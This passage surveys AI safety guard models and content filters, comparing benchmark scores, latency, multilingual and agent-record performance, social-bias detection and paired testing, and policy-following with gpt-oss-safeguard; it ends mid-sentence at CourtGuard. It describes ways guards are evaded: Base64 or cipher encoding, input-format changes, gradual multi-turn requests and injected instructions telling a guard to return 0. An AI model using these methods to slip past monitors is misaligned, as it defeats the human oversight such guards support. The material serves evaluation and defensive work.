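| Guard | Year | Parameters | Harm categories for answers | Training data |
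|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 2022 | not given | 8 | User traffic, public data and synthetic text |
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 7 billion | 6 | About 10,500 pairs labeled by Meta's red team |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 7 billion | 13 | 86,759 items, mostly synthetic |
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | 2, 9 or 27 billion | 4 | Mainly synthetic |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 8 | 1.19 million items, many labeled by Qwen models |
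| GLiGuard | 2026 | 0.3 billion | 14 | WildGuard's training set, with extra labels from GPT-4.1 |

### Qwen3Guard and GLiGuard

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, adds a third label to "safe" and "unsafe": "controversial", for text that some deployers would allow and others would not. To find such text, the team split its training data in half. It trained a strict guard and a lenient guard on each half by varying the proportion of safe examples, and ran both on the other half. The team labeled text controversial when the two guards classified it differently. A deployer can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

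On English tests, the largest Qwen3Guard averages an F1 of 90.0 for prompts and 83.9 for answers, counting whichever mode scored higher on each test. With one mode for every test, its average for prompts is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a multilingual guard. Its average for answers is 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, still ahead of the best competitor, WildGuard, at 79.9. A deployer who knows how strict the policy is can reasonably choose a mode, but the other guards in the comparison had no such choice.

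Most guard models write their verdict one word at a time, as a chatbot would. GLiGuard, a much smaller model, reads the labels and the text together and scores every label in one pass. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) compared it with six guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters on five tests of prompts and four of answers.

| Guard | Parameters | Average F1, prompts | Average F1, answers |
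|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (strict mode) | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 84.6 | 75.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 89.4 | 69.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 |

For short texts, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. For a deployer who must check every answer before showing it, that difference could easily outweigh a point or two of F1. GLiGuard did poorly on XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless requests that sound dangerous. It scored 74.3 on the answers, while WildGuard scored 94.7. A chatbot for programmers, who often ask how to kill a process, might do better with a slower model.

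Every guard in the table did worse on answers than on prompts, and PolyGuard fell from first place to sixth. An output filter judges answers, so a buyer who looks only at scores for prompts could pick the wrong guard. The averages for prompts and answers come from different benchmarks, but the gap also appears when both come from the same exchanges. On its own test set, WildGuard has an F1 of 88.9 for prompts and 75.4 for answers.

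The labels for answers are also less reliable than those for prompts. When Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with a majority vote of human annotators, the two agreed on 92% of prompts but only 82% of answers. An answer can begin with a refusal and then include some of the harmful instructions, or comply with a harmful request too vaguely to be useful, and people may disagree about whether either is unsafe.

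### Specialized fields

General-purpose guards can miss harm in technical language. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, give the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the request is for help misleading people about how risky an asset is.

They built a test of such cases by gathering 2,646 technical terms in finance, medicine and law from Wikipedia and having GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them. Three language models labeled the results. On answers in the 2,275-item test set, their guard, ExpGuard, scored an F1 of 92.7, compared with 84.2 for Llama Guard 3 and 77.4 for WildGuard. Medicine was the hardest field for both ExpGuard (86.2) and WildGuard (62.8). OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective each scored 0.6, but neither has a category for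 bad financial or legal advice, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well they find the harms they were designed for.

Jargon explains less of this gap than it seems to. When Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without the specialized examples, its F1 fell from 93.3 to 85.3 on prompts but only from 92.7 to 92.0 on answers. The retrained model still beat WildGuard on answers by more than 14 points, so most of ExpGuard's lead there must come from something other than specialized training. One possible cause is that the same three models labeled ExpGuard's training data and produced the initial labels for its test.

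Some of those labels are also debatable. One example labeled harmful explains arbitrage betting, which means placing bets with several bookmakers to guarantee a profit. Yet the explanation for the label includes the caveat that this "isn't always illegal". Experts checked only the finance labels, and those experts co-wrote the paper.

### Reasoning traces and disguised requests

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some applications show this reasoning to users. The reasoning can contain harmful details even when the model goes on to refuse the request. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to get mace past airport security. In its reasoning, the model describes ways to hide the mace, and then it declines to help.

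Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards on 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer in English and Chinese. Four models wrote the responses, two of them altered to refuse less. The average F1 was 75.8 for prompts, 70.5 for final answers and 66.3 for reasoning. WildGuard dropped from 69.9 on answers to 59.6 on reasoning, and the largest Qwen3Guard dropped from 83.6 to 75.7, even though the Qwen team had included reasoning in the training data.

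The best guard for answers, YuFeng-XGuard, missed 10.6% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 14.8% of safe ones. At those rates, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct in a service where one answer in 1,000 is a violation. The false positive rate on ordinary traffic may well be lower, since TRACE's safe answers include replies to harmful requests, which are harder to judge than small talk.

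Even the strongest guards did badly when attackers encoded the prompt. YuFeng-XGuard's F1 on the final answers dropped to 35.2 when attackers wrote requests in a simple cipher or in Base64, a standard way of turning data into letters and digits. Guards were also poor at identifying the kind of harm. Among the models that assign categories to prompts, the best had an F1 of 62.3 for choosing the right one. A deployer who wants to send self-harm cases to a crisis line and fraud cases to an investigator therefore can't rely on the category as much as on the verdict.

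### Other languages

Inan and colleagues warned that they had fine-tuned Llama Guard only on English and could not promise that it would work in other languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that another guard model, WildGuard, does much worse in Arabic than in English. Its F1 falls from 74.5 to 44.4 on answers and from 93.9 to 17.3 on a separate set of prompts. Qwen3Guard, which was trained on many languages, scores between about 77 and 79 on answers in all the major languages tested.

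In TRACE, 17 of the 18 guards scored higher in Chinese than in English on both prompts and final answers, though the prompts differed between the two languages. In the Qwen report, the largest Qwen3Guard leads WildGuard by an average of 25.6 points across four tests of Chinese answers. One of those tests is an in-house set about politically sensitive topics, a category that most other guards lack, and without it the lead is about 10 points.

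### Conversations and agent records

Guards trained on single exchanges can also fail when the harm is spread over a longer record. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on ATBench, a collection of records of agents' tool use. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 7.3 and the smallest Qwen3Guard had 9.8, although the smallest Qwen3Guard scores 76 to 86 on most ordinary tests of answers. An F1 that low usually means that a guard missed nearly all the harmful records.

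To fix this, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases from public datasets and rewrote each one in several forms, including a conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. They trained the smallest Qwen3Guard to form similar internal representations of different versions of the same case. They also penalized it for overconfidence, because an application may use a guard's confidence to decide which cases to send to a person. The resulting model, UniGuard, has 0.6 billion parameters and scored 66.4 on ATBench, about the same as GPT-5.2, a much larger general-purpose model. AgentDoG, a guard built for agent records, scored 71.1. The gap between UniGuard's average confidence and its accuracy fell from 49 points to 8, and its scores on ordinary prompts and answers hardly changed.

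This is a large improvement, but an F1 of 66 still leaves many errors, and UniGuard's training records are synthetic. ATBench also tests how well a model judges finished records, by which point it is too late to stop a tool call.

The format of a guard's input can greatly affect how many attacks it catches. Kim retrained three guards on long conversations that gradually lead up to a harmful request, keeping only the user's messages to save computing time. Qwen3Guard caught 93.8% of the attacks when the messages were listed with hyphens, but 33.6% when they were numbered. Another guard, Nvidia's Nemotron, did better with numbers than with hyphens. Developers therefore need to test such guards in the exact format their application will use.

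### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

The same guard can have very different scores in two papers. One reason is that there is no standard taxonomy, so researchers have to translate one list of harms into another. Inan and colleagues did this by giving each text the highest of the tool's category scores:

overall score = max(score for category 1, …, score for category n).

Under this rule, a tool that flags gun-making instructions as hate speech still gets full credit. It gets no credit for harms that its own policy allows, which is why OpenAI's service scored near zero on financial advice. *UNIGUARD* likewise reduces other guards' labels to safe and unsafe before comparing them. Guards that read a new policy each time, such as *SingGuard* (2026), avoid part of the problem because researchers can give them the test's own rules.

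Two policies with the same categories can differ in strictness. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set of prompts, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The model is the same in each case, so a difference of 14 or 15 points between two guards may only show that one guard's strictness is closer to that of the people who labeled the test.

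Those labels often come from other language models. GPT-4 helped label WildGuard's training data, Qwen models labeled much of Qwen3Guard's, and most of TRACE's labels are majority votes of three models. As with Perspective, a guard that shares the labelers' mistakes will look more accurate than it is. Human labels are imperfect too. Three annotators labeled each answer in WildGuard's test set, and their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

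Test sets also tend to resemble the training data. Llama Guard's own test set is a random quarter of the data that Meta collected for it, and WildGuard's test exchanges come from the same synthetic data as its training set. GLiGuard was trained on WildGuard's training set and tested on WildGuard's test prompts. *SingGuard* describes training on dataset families that also appear in its evaluation, with the test portions held out. Holding out the test items prevents a model from memorizing them, but they still share the training data's writing style and labeling rules, which a new deployer's traffic won't.

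Finally, papers use different measures. *ShieldGemma* reports beating WildGuard by 4.3% in AUPRC on public benchmarks. In the Qwen team's tests of answers, WildGuard beats the largest ShieldGemma by 14 points of F1. This may be partly because ShieldGemma's default threshold is badly placed, which would lower its F1 but not its AUPRC. A deployer can correct that by choosing a new threshold using a few hundred labeled answers from its own service, but a new threshold won't help with a harm the guard never learned to recognize.

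## Detecting social bias with Granite Guardian

A chatbot's reply can be prejudiced without containing an insult or threat, so a guard trained to find hate speech may let it through. Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, has a separate label for such prejudice, called social bias. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) presented the first versions, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Version 4.1 followed in April 2026.

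### How the label works

Padhi and colleagues define social bias as systemic prejudice against groups with a shared identity or characteristic, including attitudes that "unfairly favor or disfavor certain groups". Their examples use invented peoples. In one, a user asks what makes a good leader, and the chatbot answers politely but with stereotypes, saying that Karethians have historically seemed more resilient, while many people see Dravaren as nurturing and better suited to supporting roles.

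To check an answer, the application sends Granite Guardian the exchange, the definition of one risk and an instruction to reply "Yes" or "No". The score depends on the 20 most likely first words of the reply. If Y is the total probability of the variants of "yes" among them and N is the total for "no", then

risk score = Y / (Y + N).

For example, if Y = 0.6 and N = 0.2, the score is 0.75. The deployer compares the score with a threshold. Each check uses one definition, so separate verdicts on bias and violence take two runs. A general "harm" definition covers both in one run, but a flag doesn't show which of them the model found.

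### Where the training data came from

Padhi and colleagues started with prompts from the Anthropic collection that Meta had used for Llama Guard. Two IBM models and one Mistral model generated the answers, and three people independently labeled each of the 7,000 prompt-answer pairs. The annotators then labeled 1,000 more pairs that an early version of Granite Guardian had classified with the least confidence, and about 2,000 pairs that language models had generated.

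The machine-written prompts covered seven kinds of stereotyping and discrimination, including caste, disability and body shaming. Other prompts were harmless but sounded harmful, including some about discrimination against made-up groups. These harmless prompts were meant to teach the model not to flag a text just because of its topic.

The annotators' definition was shorter than the one the model receives. Theirs covered prejudice "against a group" but did not mention unfairly favoring one, so they might have labeled an answer that praised Karethians as natural leaders as safe. Perspective's raters, by contrast, used a broader definition than the published one.

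Agreement between annotators was 0.87 for bias and about 0.7 for jailbreaks, but Padhi and colleagues do not name the statistic. If it is the share of matching labels, the bias figure may be high mainly because most texts contain no bias. All 18 annotators they list were in the United States. Ten were white, four African American, three Hispanic or Latin American and one Native American. People with other backgrounds might have noticed different biases, such as caste prejudice.

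### IBM's older filter

IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes an older filter for hate, abuse and profanity (HAP) on watsonx.ai, the company's AI platform. The HAP filter splits text into sentences and scores each one between 0 and 1. If part of an answer reaches the threshold, the platform replaces that part with "[Potentially harmful text removed]". The filter is on by default, works only in English and checks both prompts and answers.

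It checks for hostile or crude language. IBM's definition of hate speech requires an intent to hurt, humiliate or insult a group, or to promote violence or disorder, and the answer about Karethians shows none of these. Scoring each sentence separately could also miss a stereotype that depends on comparing a sentence about one group with a sentence about another.

Granite Guardian therefore supplements the HAP filter. But the same documentation lists it only as a beta feature for checking user input, so only the HAP filter checks answers on the platform. Deployers who run Granite Guardian themselves can also apply the social-bias label to answers. For those who need a faster model that uses less compute, IBM also publishes a small HAP model under the Granite Guardian name.

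### How much bias it catches

IBM's published results include no score for the social bias label. Padhi and colleagues concentrated on the general harm definition and on answers that their source documents don't support, because standards for testing the other risks were still developing. They also report that the jailbreak definition caught every jailbreak prompt in one dataset. On a combined set of harm benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for Llama Guard 3. A deployer who needs few false alarms would miss most of the harm in these benchmarks, because the model caught 29% of harmful texts when allowed to flag only 1% of safe ones, and 7% when allowed to flag only 0.1%.

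IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* reports an F1 of 0.79 for the current version on general harm, slightly below the 0.81 of version 3.3. It also reports results for unsupported answers and faulty tool calls, but gives no separate results for social bias, violence or profanity. These figures therefore don't show whether the model detects social bias better or worse than other risks.

Some outside evidence on version 3.0 comes from *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models* (Gueorguieva and Caliskan, 2026), which paired each of three language models with a guard from the same company. Biased answers fell by 10.4% with Granite Guardian, 7.8% with Mistral's moderation service and 1.4% with Llama Guard 3. These modest reductions can't be used to rank the guards, because each guard worked with a different language model. The guards checked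 prompts and often failed to recognize their biased intent. Checking the answers might work better.

Social bias is hard to detect partly because using a stereotype differs from mentioning it. "Women can't do math" uses a stereotype, while "It is a myth that women can't do math" mentions it to reject it. *When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Padhi and colleagues) identifies this distinction as the main source of errors in early versions of an IBM bias detector.

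Bias can also appear in response to innocent questions. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) used a language model to play a user who avoided stating stereotypes and adapted each question to the previous answer. When the researchers ran ShieldGemma, Google's guard, on the finished conversations, it passed some biased answers. ShieldGemma has categories for harassment and hate speech but none for bias, so it may have applied its own policy correctly.

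### Bias across many answers

A better detector would help with stereotypes that appear in an answer, but not with unequal treatment, where each answer is acceptable on its own and the bias lies in the difference between answers.

Suppose a recruitment firm uses a model to write a letter about each job applicant, either recommending an interview or not. To test the model, the firm takes 1,000 applications and makes two copies of each, identical except for the name. One copy gets a name from set A, typical of one ethnic group, and the other a name from set B, typical of another. The model recommends interviews for 600 of the copies with A names and 500 of the copies with B names.

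A two-proportion test shows whether a gap this large could easily be chance. It divides the gap by the variation to expect if names made no difference, using the overall recommendation rate of 55%:

z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 4.5.

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, less than once in 100,000 tests. But none of the letters is offensive. A typical rejection might be for too little experience, which is a normal reason. An output filter would flag none of the letters, however accurate it was, because it receives one letter at a time and the bias can be detected only by comparing that letter with the other copy.

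The remedy is paired testing, which means running the same input twice with only the name or group changed and comparing the results. Suppose the 1,000 pairs came out like this:

| | B copy recommended | B copy rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy recommended | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| A copy rejected | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

In 800 pairs the name made no difference. Among the other 200, the A name won 150 times and the B name 50 times. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data, uses only these 200:

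z = (150 − 50) / √(150 + 50) ≈ 7.1.

This is stronger evidence than the first test gave, because comparing each file with its own copy removes the differences between strong and weak applicants. The firm can also read the 200 pairs to see what reasons the model gave. But it needs enough files, because with 100 applications and the same rates, the first test would give a z of only 1.4, which could easily be chance.

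If the test shows a gap, the firm can change the model or its instructions, or remove names from the files before the model processes them. It should then test again, since a school or club membership can reveal the same information as a name.

Researchers use the same method to study refusals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) fills the same prompt templates with different demographic groups and compares how models refuse. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) varies the user instead, opening each conversation with a short user biography before making a sensitive request.

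Refusals can also hide bias. Models that interpret images often decline to answer questions about the person in a photo, which leaves too few answers to compare. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this by asking about something unrelated and using the photo only to show who the user is. Every model tested gave measurably different answers to different demographic groups, though proprietary models showed smaller differences than open ones.

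### What a BBQ score measures

Developers often report a model's score on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about short stories. A question in the same style might be: "A teenager and a retiree each took a laptop to a repair shop. Who had forgotten the password?" The choices are the teenager, the retiree and "can't be determined". The answer isn't in the story, so the last choice is correct, and a model that picks the retiree is probably relying on a stereotype. A second version adds that the teenager had forgotten the password, to test whether the stereotype overrides a stated fact.

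A BBQ score is evidence about the model's choices, but not about how well a filter works. In the example, the biased answer is "the retiree", which no sensible filter would block. A model could also do well on BBQ and still recommend fewer applicants with B names.

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models detect bias in text. The researchers combined twelve datasets, including BBQ, and joined BBQ's stories to their answers. Llama Guard 3, the guard model they tried, failed to detect subtle social biases. If it missed some of the BBQ texts, the misses may be defensible, because the researchers used the versions of the stories that state the answer, and reporting a stated fact is arguably not prejudice. Overall, smaller models trained specifically to detect bias did well, but they were weaker on texts that targeted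 several groups at once.

### Bias in the filters themselves

A filter can also cause unequal treatment, as Perspective did through its errors on identity terms and dialect. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) checked whether other commercial services made similar errors.

The audit covered five services between March and August 2024, using more than 5 million queries and four datasets, each half hateful and half harmless. The table shows the results for two of the datasets. Civil Comments consists of fairly long online comments in which the hate is mostly explicit. ToxiGen consists of short, partly machine-written texts in which the hate is implicit, with few slurs or threats.

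| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
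| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's 33.2% is probably too low. The audit also gives OpenAI's accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%, which would mean that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts if the dataset was balanced.

The services tended to flag too many harmless texts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. In the most extreme case, Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The services were more likely to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people.

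Some groups' texts may be harder to classify, so the audit also used paired testing. Hartmann and colleagues took nearly 35,000 sentences and swapped words for minority groups with words for majority groups, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Christian". On average, sentences scored 0.24 higher with "gay" than with "straight". A harmless sentence that scores 0.30 with "straight" would then score 0.54 with "gay", and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block it. Part of the gap may arise because "straight" has many meanings unrelated to sexuality. Scores were often lower for Latino and Asian people than for white people, which is consistent with the hate that the services missed. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

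To find out why the services failed, the researchers masked words in misclassified texts to estimate how much each word had contributed to the score. They then read 928 of the wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 of the missed ones. Neutral statements that named a group made up 15% to 27% of the false flags for four of the services, and 6% for Perspective. The researchers also found errors in the datasets, as they judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false flags to be hateful.

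A deployer can correct some of these errors by changing the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught much of the hate it missed. But no single threshold removes a gap between the scores for "gay" and "straight".

The audit reports no reply from any of the five providers, but it quotes Google's disclaimer that users "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." The audit tested the 2024 versions of the services, mostly on text that people wrote, so its results may not hold for newer versions or for chatbots' answers. It did not test Granite Guardian, but a deployer can run the word-swap test on that or any other filter, using a few hundred harmless answers from its own service.

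## Applying a written policy with gpt-oss-safeguard

A pharmacy's chatbot may need rules that no general list of harms includes, such as when it may recommend one hay fever tablet over another. To teach a traditional classifier such a rule, the pharmacy would have to collect and label thousands of answers, then retrain the classifier whenever the rule changed. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that receive the written policy along with the text to classify, so the pharmacy can change a rule by editing the policy.

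### How it works

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier infers a policy's rules from examples that people labeled under them, without ever being given the policy itself. Llama Guard and Granite Guardian are closer to gpt-oss-safeguard because their prompts include short definitions of harm, but they give a one-word verdict without writing out any reasoning. gpt-oss-safeguard can take several pages of rules and exceptions, and it writes out its reasoning before returning a label in whatever form the policy specifies.

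The gpt-oss-safeguard models are versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable language models, trained further on classification. Microsoft Foundry's catalog page *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists 117 billion parameters for the larger model (120b) and 21 billion for the smaller (20b). Both follow the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. To train Safety Reasoner, OpenAI had a model label texts under given policies and rewarded it for matching the judgments of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often has Safety Reasoner apply a strict policy at first, then adjusts the policy as it learns which risks are real.

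OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy in four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria, and examples close to the boundary. A short policy for the pharmacy might look like this:

- Instruction: Return 1 if the chatbot's answer breaks a rule and 0 if it does not. Name the rule.
- Definition: "Personal advice" is a recommendation based on something the customer has said about themselves.
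- Violates (1): Rule A. The answer gives personal advice about medicines.
- Safe (0): Rule B. The answer gives general facts about a medicine, such as its price or side effects.
- Examples: "These tablets can cause drowsiness" is 0. "With your asthma, avoid ibuprofen" is 1.

Suppose a customer with hay fever mentions having to drive in the afternoon, and the chatbot recommends the non-drowsy tablets. The recommendation depends on what the customer said, so it breaks Rule A and the correct label is 1. The pharmacy decides that this is too strict, because any shop assistant would say the same, and adds an exception:

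- Rule C (overrides Rule A): The answer may recommend a non-prescription product based on the customer's plans, but not on a pregnancy, another medicine or any illness other than the one the product treats.

Under the new version, the correct label for the same answer is 0. If the chatbot had chosen the tablets because the customer was pregnant, the correct label would still be 1.

The user guide advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually" and to state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. It also recommends keeping a policy to about 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words), although the models can handle around 10,000.

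### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, with the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking, and with the gpt-oss models they came from.

| Model | Every policy judged correctly | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
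| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column comes from an internal test in which the model received several policies at once. OpenAI counted a text as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy, so a text with one wrong label scored the same as a text with all labels wrong. If a model is right about each policy with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n policies right with probability qⁿ. With 15 policies and 95% accuracy on each, that is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. With three policies, 77% accuracy on each would give about the same score. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the 46.3% could reflect a good filter or a poor one.

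The other two tests use F1, a less strict measure that counts each violation the model finds. OpenAI published the 2022 set with its moderation classifier, and ToxicChat consists of real user queries to an open-source chatbot. The extra training raised the 120b model's score by less than 3 points on each of these tests, compared with about 14 points on the test with several policies.

A guard with fixed categories can do at least as well on ordinary toxicity. The largest Qwen3Guard scores 82.8 on ToxicChat in loose mode, which is higher than any score in the table.

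A score also depends on the policy the testers wrote. For ToxicChat, OpenAI used a short prompt adapted from its own policies and got an F1 of 79.9%. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 32% for the 20b model on 270 ToxicChat items, using a policy based on the MLCommons taxonomy. None of the 21 systems tested on those items exceeded 58%, so most likely the policies' definitions of harm differ from the one behind the dataset's labels.

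### Slow answers and unreliable reasoning

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of guards, offers some support for this. Qwen3Guard in strict mode detected a larger share of harmful answers than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in ten of eleven categories, including 100% against 80.7% for sexual content. But these figures don't show how often each guard flags harmless answers, which a strict guard may do more often.

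Reasoning also makes the model slow. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took an average of 13.3 seconds per text, while the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 took 0.05. At 13.3 seconds per text, a service with 1,000,000 answers a day would need about 154 graphics processors running around the clock. Processing many texts together would require far fewer, but the computing power needed is substantial even for OpenAI, which has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for some recent launches on safety reasoning.

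One way OpenAI reduces the computation, for subjects such as biology and self-harm, is to have a small, fast classifier pick out the texts on that subject so that Safety Reasoner judges only those. If this first check sent 2% of the answers in the example to Safety Reasoner, three or four processors would be enough. Safety Reasoner never receives a violation that the first check misses, so the first check has to flag doubtful texts too. It also needs its own way of recognizing the subject, which a deployer with an unusual rule may not have. The pharmacy could start with a list of product names, which needs no training.

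OpenAI's other method is to send some answers immediately and have Safety Reasoner check them afterwards, so that OpenAI can still intervene if an answer was unsafe. This keeps the chatbot fast, but the user may read a harmful answer before OpenAI intervenes. Delayed review would be a poor choice for a tool call that sends money or deletes a file.

Other developers have tried to make the model itself faster. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on contradictory examples so that it would learn to interpret policies instead of memorizing one. It returns a label in under 200 milliseconds, and they report that it matches or beats much larger models in seven areas of harm.

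The models' written reasoning can also be wrong. OpenAI did not train the models to make their reasoning look acceptable, because it wants the reasoning to show how they decide. The reasoning can therefore contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy. A moderator who checks only whether the explanation sounds sensible could approve a wrong label, or reject a correct one because of an error in the explanation.

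The models may also be open to prompt injection from the text they are judging. For example, a chatbot's answer can include text copied from a web page, and that text could contain an instruction for the guard to return 0. One of OpenAI's tests measured how often the models resisted user messages meant to make them break a developer's instruction. The 20b guard resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the gpt-oss model it came from. OpenAI ran this test with the models acting as chatbots, so the rates may differ for classification.

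### When rules depend on other rules

The pharmacy's policy has three rules, but many companies have dozens, with exceptions that refer to one another. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply such policies. They used language models to write 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, in ten areas such as privacy and fraud, and to write three policies for each conversation.

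The first policy has about 16 rules that a model can check separately. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. Rule C, for example, is an exception that allows an answer Rule A alone would forbid. Conditions make the policy stricter, for example by requiring an extra warning if the customer is under 16. The third policy has a similar structure but uses invented concepts and terms, so that a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety rules.

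The task is to list every rule that the conversation breaks, usually about six. The table shows how often a model's list was exactly right.

| Model | Single rules | Interacting rules | Unfamiliar framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy at once | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
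| One rule at a time | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

With the whole policy in the prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got the full list right when rules interacted. The policy's length may be part of the reason. For the same conversations, prompts with the second policy are about 1,200 tokens longer than prompts with the first, so the second policy must be at least twice as long as OpenAI recommends.

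When Zhang and colleagues had the 120b model judge one rule at a time, its score on interacting rules rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. A deployer could do the same, but it would need about 29 runs per conversation and would have to organize the relevant parts of its policy for each rule in advance, as the researchers did. Even with this method, the model did badly with unfamiliar terms.

Models often misapplied single rules by reacting to a matching phrase without checking who had said it or whether the chatbot had rejected it. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes attributed a view to the chatbot when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. IBM's bias detector made the same kind of mistake with stereotypes. When rules interacted, models tended to apply an exception because one detail fitted it, even when other details ruled it out.

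These scores understate how well the models would work as simple filters. If a conversation breaks six rules and the model finds four, its list is wrong, but an application that blocks on any violation would still have blocked the answer. Errors in the labels could also lower the scores. Other language models produced the labels, and human experts agreed with them in more than 90% of the cases they reviewed. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a perfect guard would match all 16 labels of a single-rule policy only about 85% of the time. There is no human score for comparison, and models released since the test would probably do better.

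### Does the model use the rules it receives?

A guard can get the right answer without using the policy if the policy matches what the model already considers harmful. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by deleting from each policy only the rules that a conversation had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built for custom policies, changed its verdict to "safe" only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. Changing only the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

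The experiments did not include gpt-oss-safeguard. The result for Qwen3-4B suggests that written reasoning helps a model stick to the policy, but a deployer can check this directly with a few dozen flagged answers and a copy of the policy that omits the rules those answers broke.

Training can also address the problem. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards on records that paired the same agent action with different policies. Their 4-billion-parameter model judged 89.3% of their own test records correctly, compared with 59.0% for the Qwen3Guard model they started from. On DynaBench, a benchmark by DynaGuard's developers, the AdaGuard model scored 71.8% and DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1%. Each guard did better on its own developers' test, as Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service had in 2023.

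### CourtGuard's debate

CourtGuard applies a written policy without a specially trained guard. Suleymanov and colleagues built it to work with any capable language model, which plays several roles in turn:

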